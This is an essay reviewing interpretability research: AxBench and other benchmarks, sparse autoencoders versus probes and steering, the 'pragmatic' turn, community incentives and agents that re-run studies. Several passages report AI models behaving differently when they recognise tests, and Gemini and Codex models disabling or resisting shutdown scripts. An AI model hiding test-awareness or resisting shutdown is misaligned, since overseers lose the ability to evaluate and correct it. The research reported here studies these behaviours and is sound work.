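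People who make this argument use Robert Hooke's 17th-century drawings of cells as their model case. A flaw in a lens can distort an image, but it can't produce an orderly grid of cells. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first and left them out, the cells would be just as real.

They also cite the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* describes the weights between an earlier and a later detector for curves at the same angle. The positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it, and this pattern rotates with the angle of the detectors. The pattern is clearly not noise, though people may dispute what it means.

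Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, show the limits of qualitative research. Some look highly structured mostly because the original image is. Researchers therefore have to rule out every other source of a pattern before they attribute it to the network. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with this kind of research.

SAEs raise the same difficulty. They find readable features even in random networks. Those features probably reflect structure in the text, but reading them more closely would not reveal that.

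Researchers also can't use the signal of structure to rank methods, because at best it shows that a method has found something real. If an SAE and a probe both reveal striking patterns, a researcher choosing between them still needs a test that applies to both.

### Potts's reply

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped create AxBench, is sympathetic to Olah and Jermyn's view but wary of it. In 2026 he compared interpretability with theoretical linguistics, the field he started in, which he says still has no settled paradigm. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995 and has always described Minimalism as a programme rather than a theory. It is still a programme after more than 30 years of intense study, and this has become a running joke among linguists.

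Potts's main concern is that new ideas struggle to get attention in a field without benchmarks. An unusual idea that does well on a benchmark will probably be noticed. Without benchmarks, he argues, attention goes to fashionable ideas and influential groups such as Anthropic, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He gives the example of SAEs, which by his account dominated the field from May 2024 to March 2025 without results that justified neglecting the alternatives.

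Potts's account of what happened next partly undercuts the argument. AxBench reported in January 2025 that simple methods beat SAEs, but he recalls that most negative results had little influence until prominent SAE researchers expressed their own doubts. The benchmark gave outsiders evidence without getting insiders to take it seriously. The comparison with linguistics is also only suggestive, since Minimalism might have remained a programme even with benchmarks.

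Potts concedes that benchmarks can encourage people to refine old ideas instead of trying bold new ones. He proposes making benchmarks cheap and replacing them often. His group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could afford a new version every week.

Replacing benchmarks often would make it harder to tune a method to one test. It would also make progress harder to follow, because scores from different versions are comparable only if someone runs the old methods on the new tests. Metric-learning researchers tended to skip this kind of work.

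### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team would stop trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead settle for partial understanding that helped with AI safety, and judge its progress by performance on practical tasks.

Nanda and colleagues had come to doubt some of the same metrics as Olah and Jermyn. For much of 2024, they had improved sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured the results by reconstruction and sparsity. The SAEs' errors shrank but never disappeared, and the team could not say how much a smaller error mattered. They learned much more from trying SAEs on practical tasks, where results were often poor, and then gave SAE research a lower priority. Olah and Jermyn respond to a doubtful metric by inspecting the data, whereas Nanda and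 colleagues prefer to test the method on a practical task.

They recommend that researchers first pick a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers would then choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal.

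Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests had dropped to 0%, but mainly because the model had got much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues note that in such work it is hard to verify that the change reflects the model's awareness rather than a side effect of steering.

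*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also advises trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning. It describes a study of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. The safety group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

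Each project picks its own proxy task rather than using a shared benchmark, so two teams working on similar methods may never test them on the same task. In exploratory projects, Nanda and colleagues even let researchers choose the task after seeing what they have found. A task chosen this way is a reasonable check that a discovery is useful, but it can't fairly rank a method against its rivals. Nanda and colleagues do consider baselines crucial when the contribution is a new method.

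### Objections and later responses

Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) replied with a story about Venetian glassmakers. By 1600 they were making spectacles, a practical product. In 1609 Galileo ground Venetian glass into telescope lenses and showed the Senate how to spot distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, which Bau says he had no practical reason to do. Bau wants interpretability to leave room for questions such as what it means to think. A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and changed his text. The revised story supports long-term research on a definite question more than it does following curiosity wherever it leads.

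In a comment on Nanda and colleagues' post, Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights and think some of the field should do it, but they claim that too many researchers already prefer it. Famous successes can't settle the disagreement, because few people remember the curiosity-driven projects that failed.

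In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of complete understanding, arguing that researchers can't tell when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works. But he also wants metrics, and proposes testing circuits against increasingly strict standards of faithfulness. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest standards, so researchers must begin with weaker ones.

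Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as evidence of progress. A 2022 circuit had over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. His group has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao accepts that the comparison is complicated because the group trained the newer models to be easier to interpret. One commenter doubted that complete understanding is possible, because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind.

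Gao's reply weakens the idea that an immature field should avoid metrics, since even a researcher with very ambitious goals finds imperfect metrics useful. But his strictest tests can't rank methods yet, because every method fails them equally.

In 2026, Potts said that Nanda and colleagues' post had pushed SAEs into further decline and made people around him more sceptical of interpretability in general. He thought that about four years was a short trial for complete reverse engineering, which might take 40 years or even 400, but he agreed that smaller wins made more sense for safety.

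*Balancing Rigor and Utility* endorsed the shift but warned that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the less that task may reflect their real goal. Nanda and colleagues had raised the same concern. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

Another limit is that a task can show that a method fails without showing why, and researchers need some account of why before they can decide whether to repair the method or drop it. For example, probes on SAE features failed on material unlike their training data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that this happened because the training data had not determined which features should carry over, rather than because of SAEs as such.

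As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues still treated ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as distinct approaches. They noted that models designed to be interpretable blur the boundary, but were unsure whether such models would ever lead to complete understanding.

### Which paradigms practical tasks favour

Practical tasks can settle disputes between people who share a purpose, but the critics mostly disagree about the purpose. Nanda and colleagues say they want work that makes advanced AI safer within about ten years, and especially within the next two to five. Someone who mainly wants to know how models reason has little cause to accept a ranking based on those priorities.

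The choice of tasks also favours some paradigms. Probing and representation engineering directly provide the classifiers and edits that tasks like lie detection and steering require, whereas circuits do not.

Trying simple methods first saves effort and is a sensible way to solve problems, but it can lead to very few head-to-head tests because researchers stop when an easy method works. After a change to the prompt fixed Gemini's behaviour, for example, the team had no reason to find out whether a circuit would have explained it better.

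Not all practical tasks have this bias. Nanda and colleagues also accept predictions as proxy tasks. For example, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers who study circuits could compete well at predicting the effects of untried interventions, many of which a researcher with only a probe would have little basis to predict. A benchmark could include both kinds of task and report the scores separately, as SAEBench does.

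## Separate communities and what they reward

Researchers who have a good task and a suitable score still need a reason to run a comparison. They may have to learn methods from people who publish elsewhere, and the work may bring them little credit.

### Two communities

Language-processing researchers came first, and some were analysing linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, although Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many struggled to find an audience. In 2018 these researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020. Researchers in this community studied word vectors and attention patterns, looked for neurons that respond to sentiment or syntax, and trained probes.

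Mechanistic interpretability started with images. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Saliency maps were then the main way to explain an image classifier, but researchers increasingly doubted them. Much of machine learning focused on images at the time. At ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL (computational linguistics) conference.

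Some of Olah's group moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 they switched from vision to language models. Looking for mechanisms inside a network had been a new idea in computer vision, but language researchers were already doing something similar.

Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore think the two groups differed more in culture than in methods. Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing or even in machine learning. They came because they thought language models might threaten humanity and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. From 2021, a training programme called MATS became an important way into the field. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many language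 researchers did not know this community existed, and the newcomers may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

The separation led people to reinvent methods or credit the wrong source. In a popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda traced activation patching to a paper from that year on editing facts in language models, but two groups had already used it on neural networks in 2020. Nanda considered patching a mechanistic method, but he didn't consider the paper he credited to be mechanistic work. Similarly, a 2017 method called SPINE used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to make word vectors easier to interpret, six years before Anthropic's results made the approach popular.

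In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly criticized work by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on interpreting and controlling language models through their representations, evidently *Representation Engineering*. He welcomed it as "important work" but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that body of work included direct precedents and improved baselines. The baselines matter most for head-to-head tests, because readers can't tell whether a new method is an improvement if the experiment omits its strongest predecessors.

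However, the communities are not divided by paradigm. Researchers in both train probes and patch activations. DAS, a mechanistic method, came largely from language researchers at Stanford, while *Representation Engineering* came from the safety community. The separation therefore better explains why researchers overlooked earlier versions of their own methods than why they rarely test probes against circuits.

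The communities have since moved closer. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them in 2023. Many language researchers began calling their own work mechanistic. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe still saw a gap, because mechanistic researchers were submitting to general machine-learning conferences but mostly not to the specialised language tracks. BlackboxNLP now includes work from both traditions. Its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 lists 28 full papers, including the SAE benchmark CE-Bench. The 2026 organisers include Belinkov and Aaron Mueller, who led the work on MIB.

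Tests between paradigms became more common as the communities mixed, with AxBench in January 2025 and RepBench in July 2026. This is weak evidence that separation had been the main obstacle, because by then researchers could also download ready-made SAEs and had more methods to compare.

### The incentive argument

Researchers who know each other's methods well may still have little to gain from comparing them. The argument that rewards keep these tests rare has five premises:

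1. New methods earn more credit than comparisons.
2. A comparison can only hurt a method that is already established.
3. Money and students follow fashion, so a popular method does not need to win tests.
4. Running a rival's method well is costly.
5. Outsiders cannot look inside the strongest models.

If all five hold, each researcher does best by improving methods within one paradigm, even though the field would learn more from tests between paradigms.

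### Credit for comparisons

People who organise and review interpretability research say that comparisons are hard to publish. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) describes incremental work, such as studies showing that a well-known finding holds only for certain models or datasets, as "typically challenging to publish".

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a replication or small counter-result is often not enough for a paper, so researchers put it in a blog post, social media thread or private message, where few people find it and it can be lost if deleted. In their main example, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. Readers had no good way to choose between them until a third study found that both were partly right, and that their results were not comparable because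 the experiments had used different methods.

All of this is testimony from people with an interest in the matter. The BlackboxNLP organisers were promoting a track for such work, and Lan and colleagues were proposing a platform for it. Acceptance or citation rates for comparisons and for new methods would be better evidence, but neither group gives any.

Some comparisons have brought their authors attention. Potts says that less influential groups usually get noticed by doing well on a benchmark such as AxBench. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the comparison between SAE probes and logistic regression, was later a lead author on a new method at Anthropic. His is only one case, but it doesn't suggest that negative results keep researchers from being hired.

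AxBench also introduced a new dataset and a new method, ReFT-r1. Credit for a comparison may depend on including something new. The metric-learning re-test had neither a new loss nor a new dataset, and few researchers have repeated it. If credit does depend on novelty, researchers will build new benchmarks more readily than re-run old ones, and they will often include their own method.

### What an established method risks

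The risk of a comparison depends on how much reputation each side already has. Suppose a group has a popular method and gives it a 70% chance of beating a rival. Winning would gain the group 1 unit of reputation, because people already think well of the method, and losing would cost 5. The expected result is

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

so the group stays out of the test even though it expects to win. The unknown challenger has only a 30% chance but would gain 5 from a win and lose 1 from a defeat:

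0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.8

On these invented numbers, challengers run the tests and established groups avoid them. AxBench fits this pattern, since it came from the group behind DAS, a rival to SAEs. Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's best-known demonstration of SAEs, also fits. In May 2024, Anthropic amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought the bridge into all its answers. Potts points out that the original work did not compare this with a strong baseline, such as prompting the model to talk about the bridge.

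Established groups do not always behave this way. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs, then tested them on practical tasks and published the poor results. Researchers have also used comparisons to defend a method that lost an earlier one, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for SAEs. BlackboxNLP organisers Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if researchers select the right features. A comparison can therefore help an established method, although the potential harm probably outweighs the potential benefit.

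Posting on blogs and forums hid the mechanistic community's work from language researchers, but it may also have made negative results easier to share, since a forum post does not need to satisfy a reviewer who wants something new. BlackboxNLP (2026), in its announcement of a reproducibility challenge, cites several works that found problems with interpretability methods. Two of them are LessWrong posts. One is about errors in SAE reconstructions, and the other, co-authored by Nanda, is about how hard it is to use activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

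The harm from losing a test may also be smaller than in the example with invented numbers. If Potts is right that most negative results on SAEs changed few minds, SAE researchers had little to fear from a test, but their rivals also had little to gain by running one.

### Fashion and the rush to SAEs

Saphra and Wiegreffe give the most direct evidence that money and students follow fashion. Charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Student societies at elite universities discuss it over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed in 2024 that people who had not yet started a PhD were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe think such rewards encouraged language researchers to adopt the label.

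Publication counts show the label spreading. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications:

| Search term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 3 | 9 | 23 |
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |

The first count grew almost eightfold in two years, while the second roughly doubled. But the first is very small, partly because the database leaves out blogs and forums, where much of this research appeared. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also warn that many researchers do mechanistic work without using the term, so some of the growth could come from researchers applying the term to the kind of work they already did. The counts are consistent with a fashion, but they don't show what caused it or which methods benefited.

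The fullest account for SAEs comes from Potts, a participant with a rival method, and it is a recollection rather than a study. He recalls that SAEs dominated the field between May 2024 and March 2025, and that he often met junior researchers during that time who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach. In August 2024 he wrote publicly that the convergence on SAEs seemed premature.

Potts accepts that a strong mathematical argument might have justified a large investment in SAEs before there was evidence for them, but he does not think there was such an argument. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the feature strengths, so an SAE that represents a concept with one feature of strength 2 receives the same penalty as one that splits the concept between two features of strength 1. Training therefore does not determine which features are real. He argues that, given so much uncertainty,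 the field should have spread its effort across several methods.

Potts found the end of the rush just as unreasonable, because attitudes changed so abruptly. He thinks the evidence showed only that SAEs were poor tools for certain jobs, but many people concluded that they were useless. Anthropic also seemed to move on from SAEs to transcoders and crosscoders in March 2025. A transcoder is a related sparse method that predicts a model component's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. A crosscoder does something similar across several layers.

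Other researchers support parts of this account. Saphra and Wiegreffe, writing during the rush, say Anthropic's 2023 results set off a flurry of work on SAEs, and cite eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. Nanda and colleagues say they spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by metrics they later doubted. Neither source shows that people chose SAEs because of Anthropic's prestige rather than because the method looked promising.

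Researchers also had a scientific reason to choose SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recalls that much of the field turned to learned features because single neurons seemed too complex to study directly. The paper argues that neurons are easier to describe and predict than people had assumed. If so, many researchers made the same reasonable mistake, and fashion need not fully explain their choice of SAEs.

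The concentration on SAEs affected which comparisons people ran. Once researchers agree on a method, they mostly want to know which version of it is best. SAEBench, for instance, mainly compared SAEs with each other. Researchers therefore produced a great deal of careful measurement, but little of it helped anyone decide whether to use an SAE at all.

Attention may now be returning to neurons. Two weeks after Tigges and colleagues published their work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that steering open models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. It also reported that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. According to Potts, early enthusiasm for SAEs came with no such comparison.

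### The cost of running a rival's method

Potts also estimated what it would cost to reproduce Gemma Scope, the large collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. DeepMind's researchers reported using more than 20% of the computation that OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3. Potts assumed chips that perform 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about half their theoretical maximum:

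0.2 × 3.14 × 10²³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²² operations

6.3 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 175,000 hours

At $1.20 to $2.00 an hour, that comes to between $210,000 and $350,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma to collect activations and of storing about 20 pebibytes of them (roughly 20 million gigabytes). It may also be too low for the training itself, because Potts assumed 16-bit arithmetic but believes DeepMind used 32-bit, which is slower.

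Few academic groups could afford this, but DeepMind released the SAEs, so a researcher who prefers probes can download them and test them on a Gemma model for very little money. The cost matters when someone wants a comparison on a model for which nobody has trained SAEs. They would have to train new ones, whereas a probe needs only some labelled examples and a short training run. Comparisons with SAEs therefore probably cluster on the few models that already have them.

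DAS is demanding in a different way. The researcher has to write pairs of examples whose parts correspond. In "2 × (3 + 5)" and "3 × (2 + 1)", the sums in brackets clearly play the same role, but it is unclear how to match either expression with "(1 + 2) × (3 + 5)". Potts concedes that researchers may choose examples that favour their hypothesis. Researchers also commonly train a separate DAS model for nearly every activation they might want to edit. SAEs need no matched pairs, so each side can fairly call the other's method demanding.

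Lan and colleagues are more optimistic about costs, noting that mechanistic interpretability needs fewer resources than many other fields. AxBench was also cheap to build, so cost alone can't explain why head-to-head tests are rare, at least on small open models. The skill needed to use a rival method well is probably a bigger obstacle. The dispute over steering strengths in AxBench was about whether a group had got the best out of a method it did not favour.

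### Closed models

Probes, SAEs and patching all need access to a model's activations, which companies such as Anthropic do not give outsiders for their strongest models. Outsiders could have tried the prompting baseline for Golden Gate Claude, but only Anthropic's researchers could have tested rival methods that work on the original model's activations.

In a more recent case, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, but outsiders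 could not run a rival method on the same activations. The team released its training code and trained versions for popular open models, however, so other researchers can compare the method with rivals on those models.

Outsiders can also move an experiment to open models. Anthropic had reported that the middle layers of one family of closed models contain a set of directions that steer the output. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes using an AI agent to study the same structure in open models, including when it forms during training and whether it transfers between models.

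Closed models limit which results outsiders can check, but they do little to explain why comparisons are rare. The main benchmarks use open models, and researchers can test a probe against a circuit on Gemma or Pythia without access to closed ones. The greater worry is that a ranking from small open models may not hold for the models that most people use.

### Attempts to change the rewards

The most direct attempt to reward this kind of work is BlackboxNLP's 2026 Reproducibility Challenge. Participants choose a published paper and test it in at least one of four ways:

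- **Baselines:** tune the existing baselines properly, strengthen the trivial ones or add recent rivals.
- **Ablation:** remove parts of a method to find out which ones produce its results.
- **Generalisability:** try the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Evaluation:** add other metrics, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice.

The organisers welcome negative results and encourage comparisons with random baselines. They cite *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* as part of the reason for the challenge. Participants can submit papers of up to six pages to the challenge's special track, which uses double-blind review, so they can earn ordinary academic credit for a re-test.

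The baseline option comes closest to a head-to-head test. Someone could take a paper on SAE features, add a well-tuned probe and publish the result whichever method wins. But the organisers do not require a rival from another paradigm, and because each participant picks a paper, the results will not produce a ranking. The organisers also stress that they want to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity. That wording may reassure the original researchers, but it could discourage participants from choosing the papers most likely to fail. BlackboxNLP scheduled the workshop for late October 2026 in Budapest, so it is too early to judge whether the track has changed what researchers work on.

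Machine learning as a whole has tried for longer to encourage reproducibility work. *MLRC 2026* (2026) traces the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge back to 2018, and the challenge is now an official track of NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. That gives re-tests considerable prestige but has not yet made them common. The track accepted only 16 papers in 2026, from all of machine learning, whereas NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025.

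Lan and colleagues propose moving some of this work out of papers and onto a public platform, where researchers could post replications, criticisms and partial results at any time, and experts would gradually turn good practice into guidelines. The platform would also track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so that readers could see what else is in doubt when one result fails. They cite biology, where researchers agreed in 2001 on minimum reporting standards for gene-expression experiments.

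Such a platform would make scattered replications easier to find, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active participants to be useful. If researchers avoid replications because they earn no credit for them, the platform will not be enough.

Funders have more power to change this. Charities that have given millions to mechanistic interpretability could require some grantees to test their methods against those from other paradigms, much as DARPA made speech researchers compete on the same recordings. They could also pay a neutral group to run the tests, so that comparisons have their own budget and aren't left to people promoting a method.

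### AI agents that re-run the work

Comparisons would also be more attractive if they took less time. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. It evaluates whether the conclusions match the evidence, the results can be reproduced, and the findings hold for new data or another model. Bai and colleagues tested it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had tried to replicate known research, ten in which an agent had explored an open question, and ten by human researchers.

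The agent agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and 51 that they had missed. When Bai and colleagues stopped it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%. In one project, an agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the model's, but the re-run gave 0.72. The original agent had calculated the figure on only some of the examples, which a reader could not have spotted from the report alone.

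More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, but this is weak evidence about human research. AI agents produced two thirds of the projects, and Bai and colleagues counted a check as failed if it failed in any of three runs. Many failures were also mundane, such as missing packages or mismatched array sizes. The human benchmark is weak too, because the three experts co-wrote the study and only one of them assessed any given project. Still, the experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average, so even a modest time saving would add up across a field.

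MechEvalAgent checks one study at a time, but ranking methods requires an agent that can run many of them. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with a library of 32 interpretability methods. When reproducing 16 published papers, the system ran the experiments more reliably than either Claude Code (a general coding agent) or an earlier AI research system. It also checks whether a conclusion holds when the method, dataset or model changes.

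So far, Mechanist has mostly combined methods instead of ranking them. One case study examined how a small model, Pythia-1B, separates facts from other people's beliefs. The system estimated which attention heads mattered, then disabled them. Disabling one head cut the model's accuracy at reporting what another person believed from 0.86 to 0.34. Disabling three others cut its accuracy at stating a fact, when told that someone believed otherwise, from 0.78 to 0.21. The system then used a probe to recognise which kind of question the model was answering, and amplified the matching heads. The probe and the search for important heads served different purposes, so there was no reason to test them against each other.

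A researcher could ask an agent to use the same library for a proper comparison. The agent could give each method the same number of tuning attempts and choose the settings on separate data, as Musgrave and colleagues did for metric learning. It would have no reputation tied to SAEs or DAS, but it might still know some methods better than others, so supporters of the losing method should be able to inspect its settings. Elie's experience suggests that running experiments already takes much less effort than it used to. Elie is not an expert in interpretability and would never have found the time to run the experiments by hand. But Elie also warns that the designs may not make sense to an expert, and comparisons run this way will need someone who can tell when a method has not had a fair chance.

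## Comparisons on detecting and steering concepts

Most arguments about whether an interpretability method was tested fairly concern AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. It measures how well each method detects a concept in a text and steers a model to include that concept in its answers. SAEs did badly on both tests, and their supporters have disputed the result ever since.

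### How AxBench works

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with short descriptions written by a language model. Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions for each of four layers, layers 10 and 20 of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote 72 positive training examples for each concept by answering ordinary instructions and working the concept into its answers. The 72 negative examples are Gemma's answers to instructions picked without regard to the concept. For the detection test, GPT-4o-mini also wrote hard negatives, which use a related word in the wrong sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

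This recipe costs less than $0.00006 per example. However, GPT-4o-mini generated all the positive training examples and Gemma generated all the negative ones, so a classifier could do well in training just by telling the two models' text apart. The hard negatives in the test partly correct for this, because GPT-4o-mini generated those too.

The methods that read or edit activations included a difference in means, a linear probe and SAEs. SAEs were tested in two versions. One used the feature whose description had supplied the concept, and the other, SAE-A, used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected the concept. The competing methods from outside interpretability were prompting, three kinds of finetuning, and a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and doesn't use the model's internals.

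ReFT-r1, the new method from Wu and colleagues, learns a single vector w for both tests. Its detection score for an activation h is

score(h) = ReLU(w · h)

and during training it edits every activation in the text by

h' = h + m · w

where m is the average of the k highest detection scores in that text. Training adjusts w so that the edited model is likely to produce the positive examples, and penalises detection scores outside the top k. The vector therefore has to find the concept and also push the model towards it, whereas a probe only learns to find it.

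In the detection test, each method scores every token in a passage. AxBench combines these into one score per passage, then computes an AUROC from those.

In the steering test, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept in up to 128 tokens, and each internal method tries 14 steering strengths. A language model then rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

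score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and ratings of 1, 1 and 1 give a score of 1. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores zero, and so does gibberish that repeats the concept.

No combination of ratings gives a score between 0 and 1, so the average is close to a pass rate. A method that averages 0.165 scored zero on at least 83% of its answers. A method earns points for adding some of the concept without doing much damage, and near misses score zero. Correct answers earn nothing extra, because the judge only checks that an answer is on the right topic.

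### What AxBench found

The table gives each method's average over the four sites.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA (finetuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
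| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The difference in means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied at detection, but at steering the probe scored less than half as much as the difference in means. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar result with truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Using labels to select SAE features raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, because the feature that best detects a concept often does not make the model write about it.

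The bag of words came within 0.03 of the best method on the detection test without using the model at all, so checking which words appear in a passage is enough for most of the test. Some internal methods showed a clearer advantage when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages, which left only about 1% of passages with the concept. On this version, the difference in means had an F1 of 0.71–0.79 across the four sites, compared with 0.52–0.56 for the bag of words, 0.44–0.50 for prompting and 0.24–0.32 for SAEs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) and recall (the share of passages with the concept that get flagged). Real uses of detection, such as monitoring for rare misbehaviour, are more like this version.

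Prompting's lead in the steering test came mainly from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored 0.698 and 0.731 at the two sites, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.633 and 0.509. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07 at both sites, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401.

The size of the gap also depends on which methods count as internal. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT (low-rank representation finetuning) as finetuning, but it changes the model's activations rather than its weights. If LoReFT counts as an internal method, the best score for an internal method rises from 0.543 to 0.741. LoReFT also narrowly beat prompting at one of the four sites.

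SAEs had some handicaps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs scored poorly partly because Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards particular words and miss abstract ideas. For the smaller model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base version because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. The difference in means also beat the SAEs by less than the averages suggest, doing better on 58.7% of concepts when ties count as half a win.

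### Choosing features by their effects

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. One feature in layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". When they amplified it moderately, the model wrote a sentence about a teacher, and when they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over. A feature for "hair" in layer 22 worked much better, producing a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

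To find output features, they first apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. For the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, they compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. This takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples of the concept.

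Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features were common in the first half of the model, and output features were common in the last third. This helps explain why SAE-A failed at steering, because it chose features by what they respond to.

On AxBench's concepts, filtering by output score raised the SAE results considerably:

| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
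|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported it | 1.075 | 1.072 |

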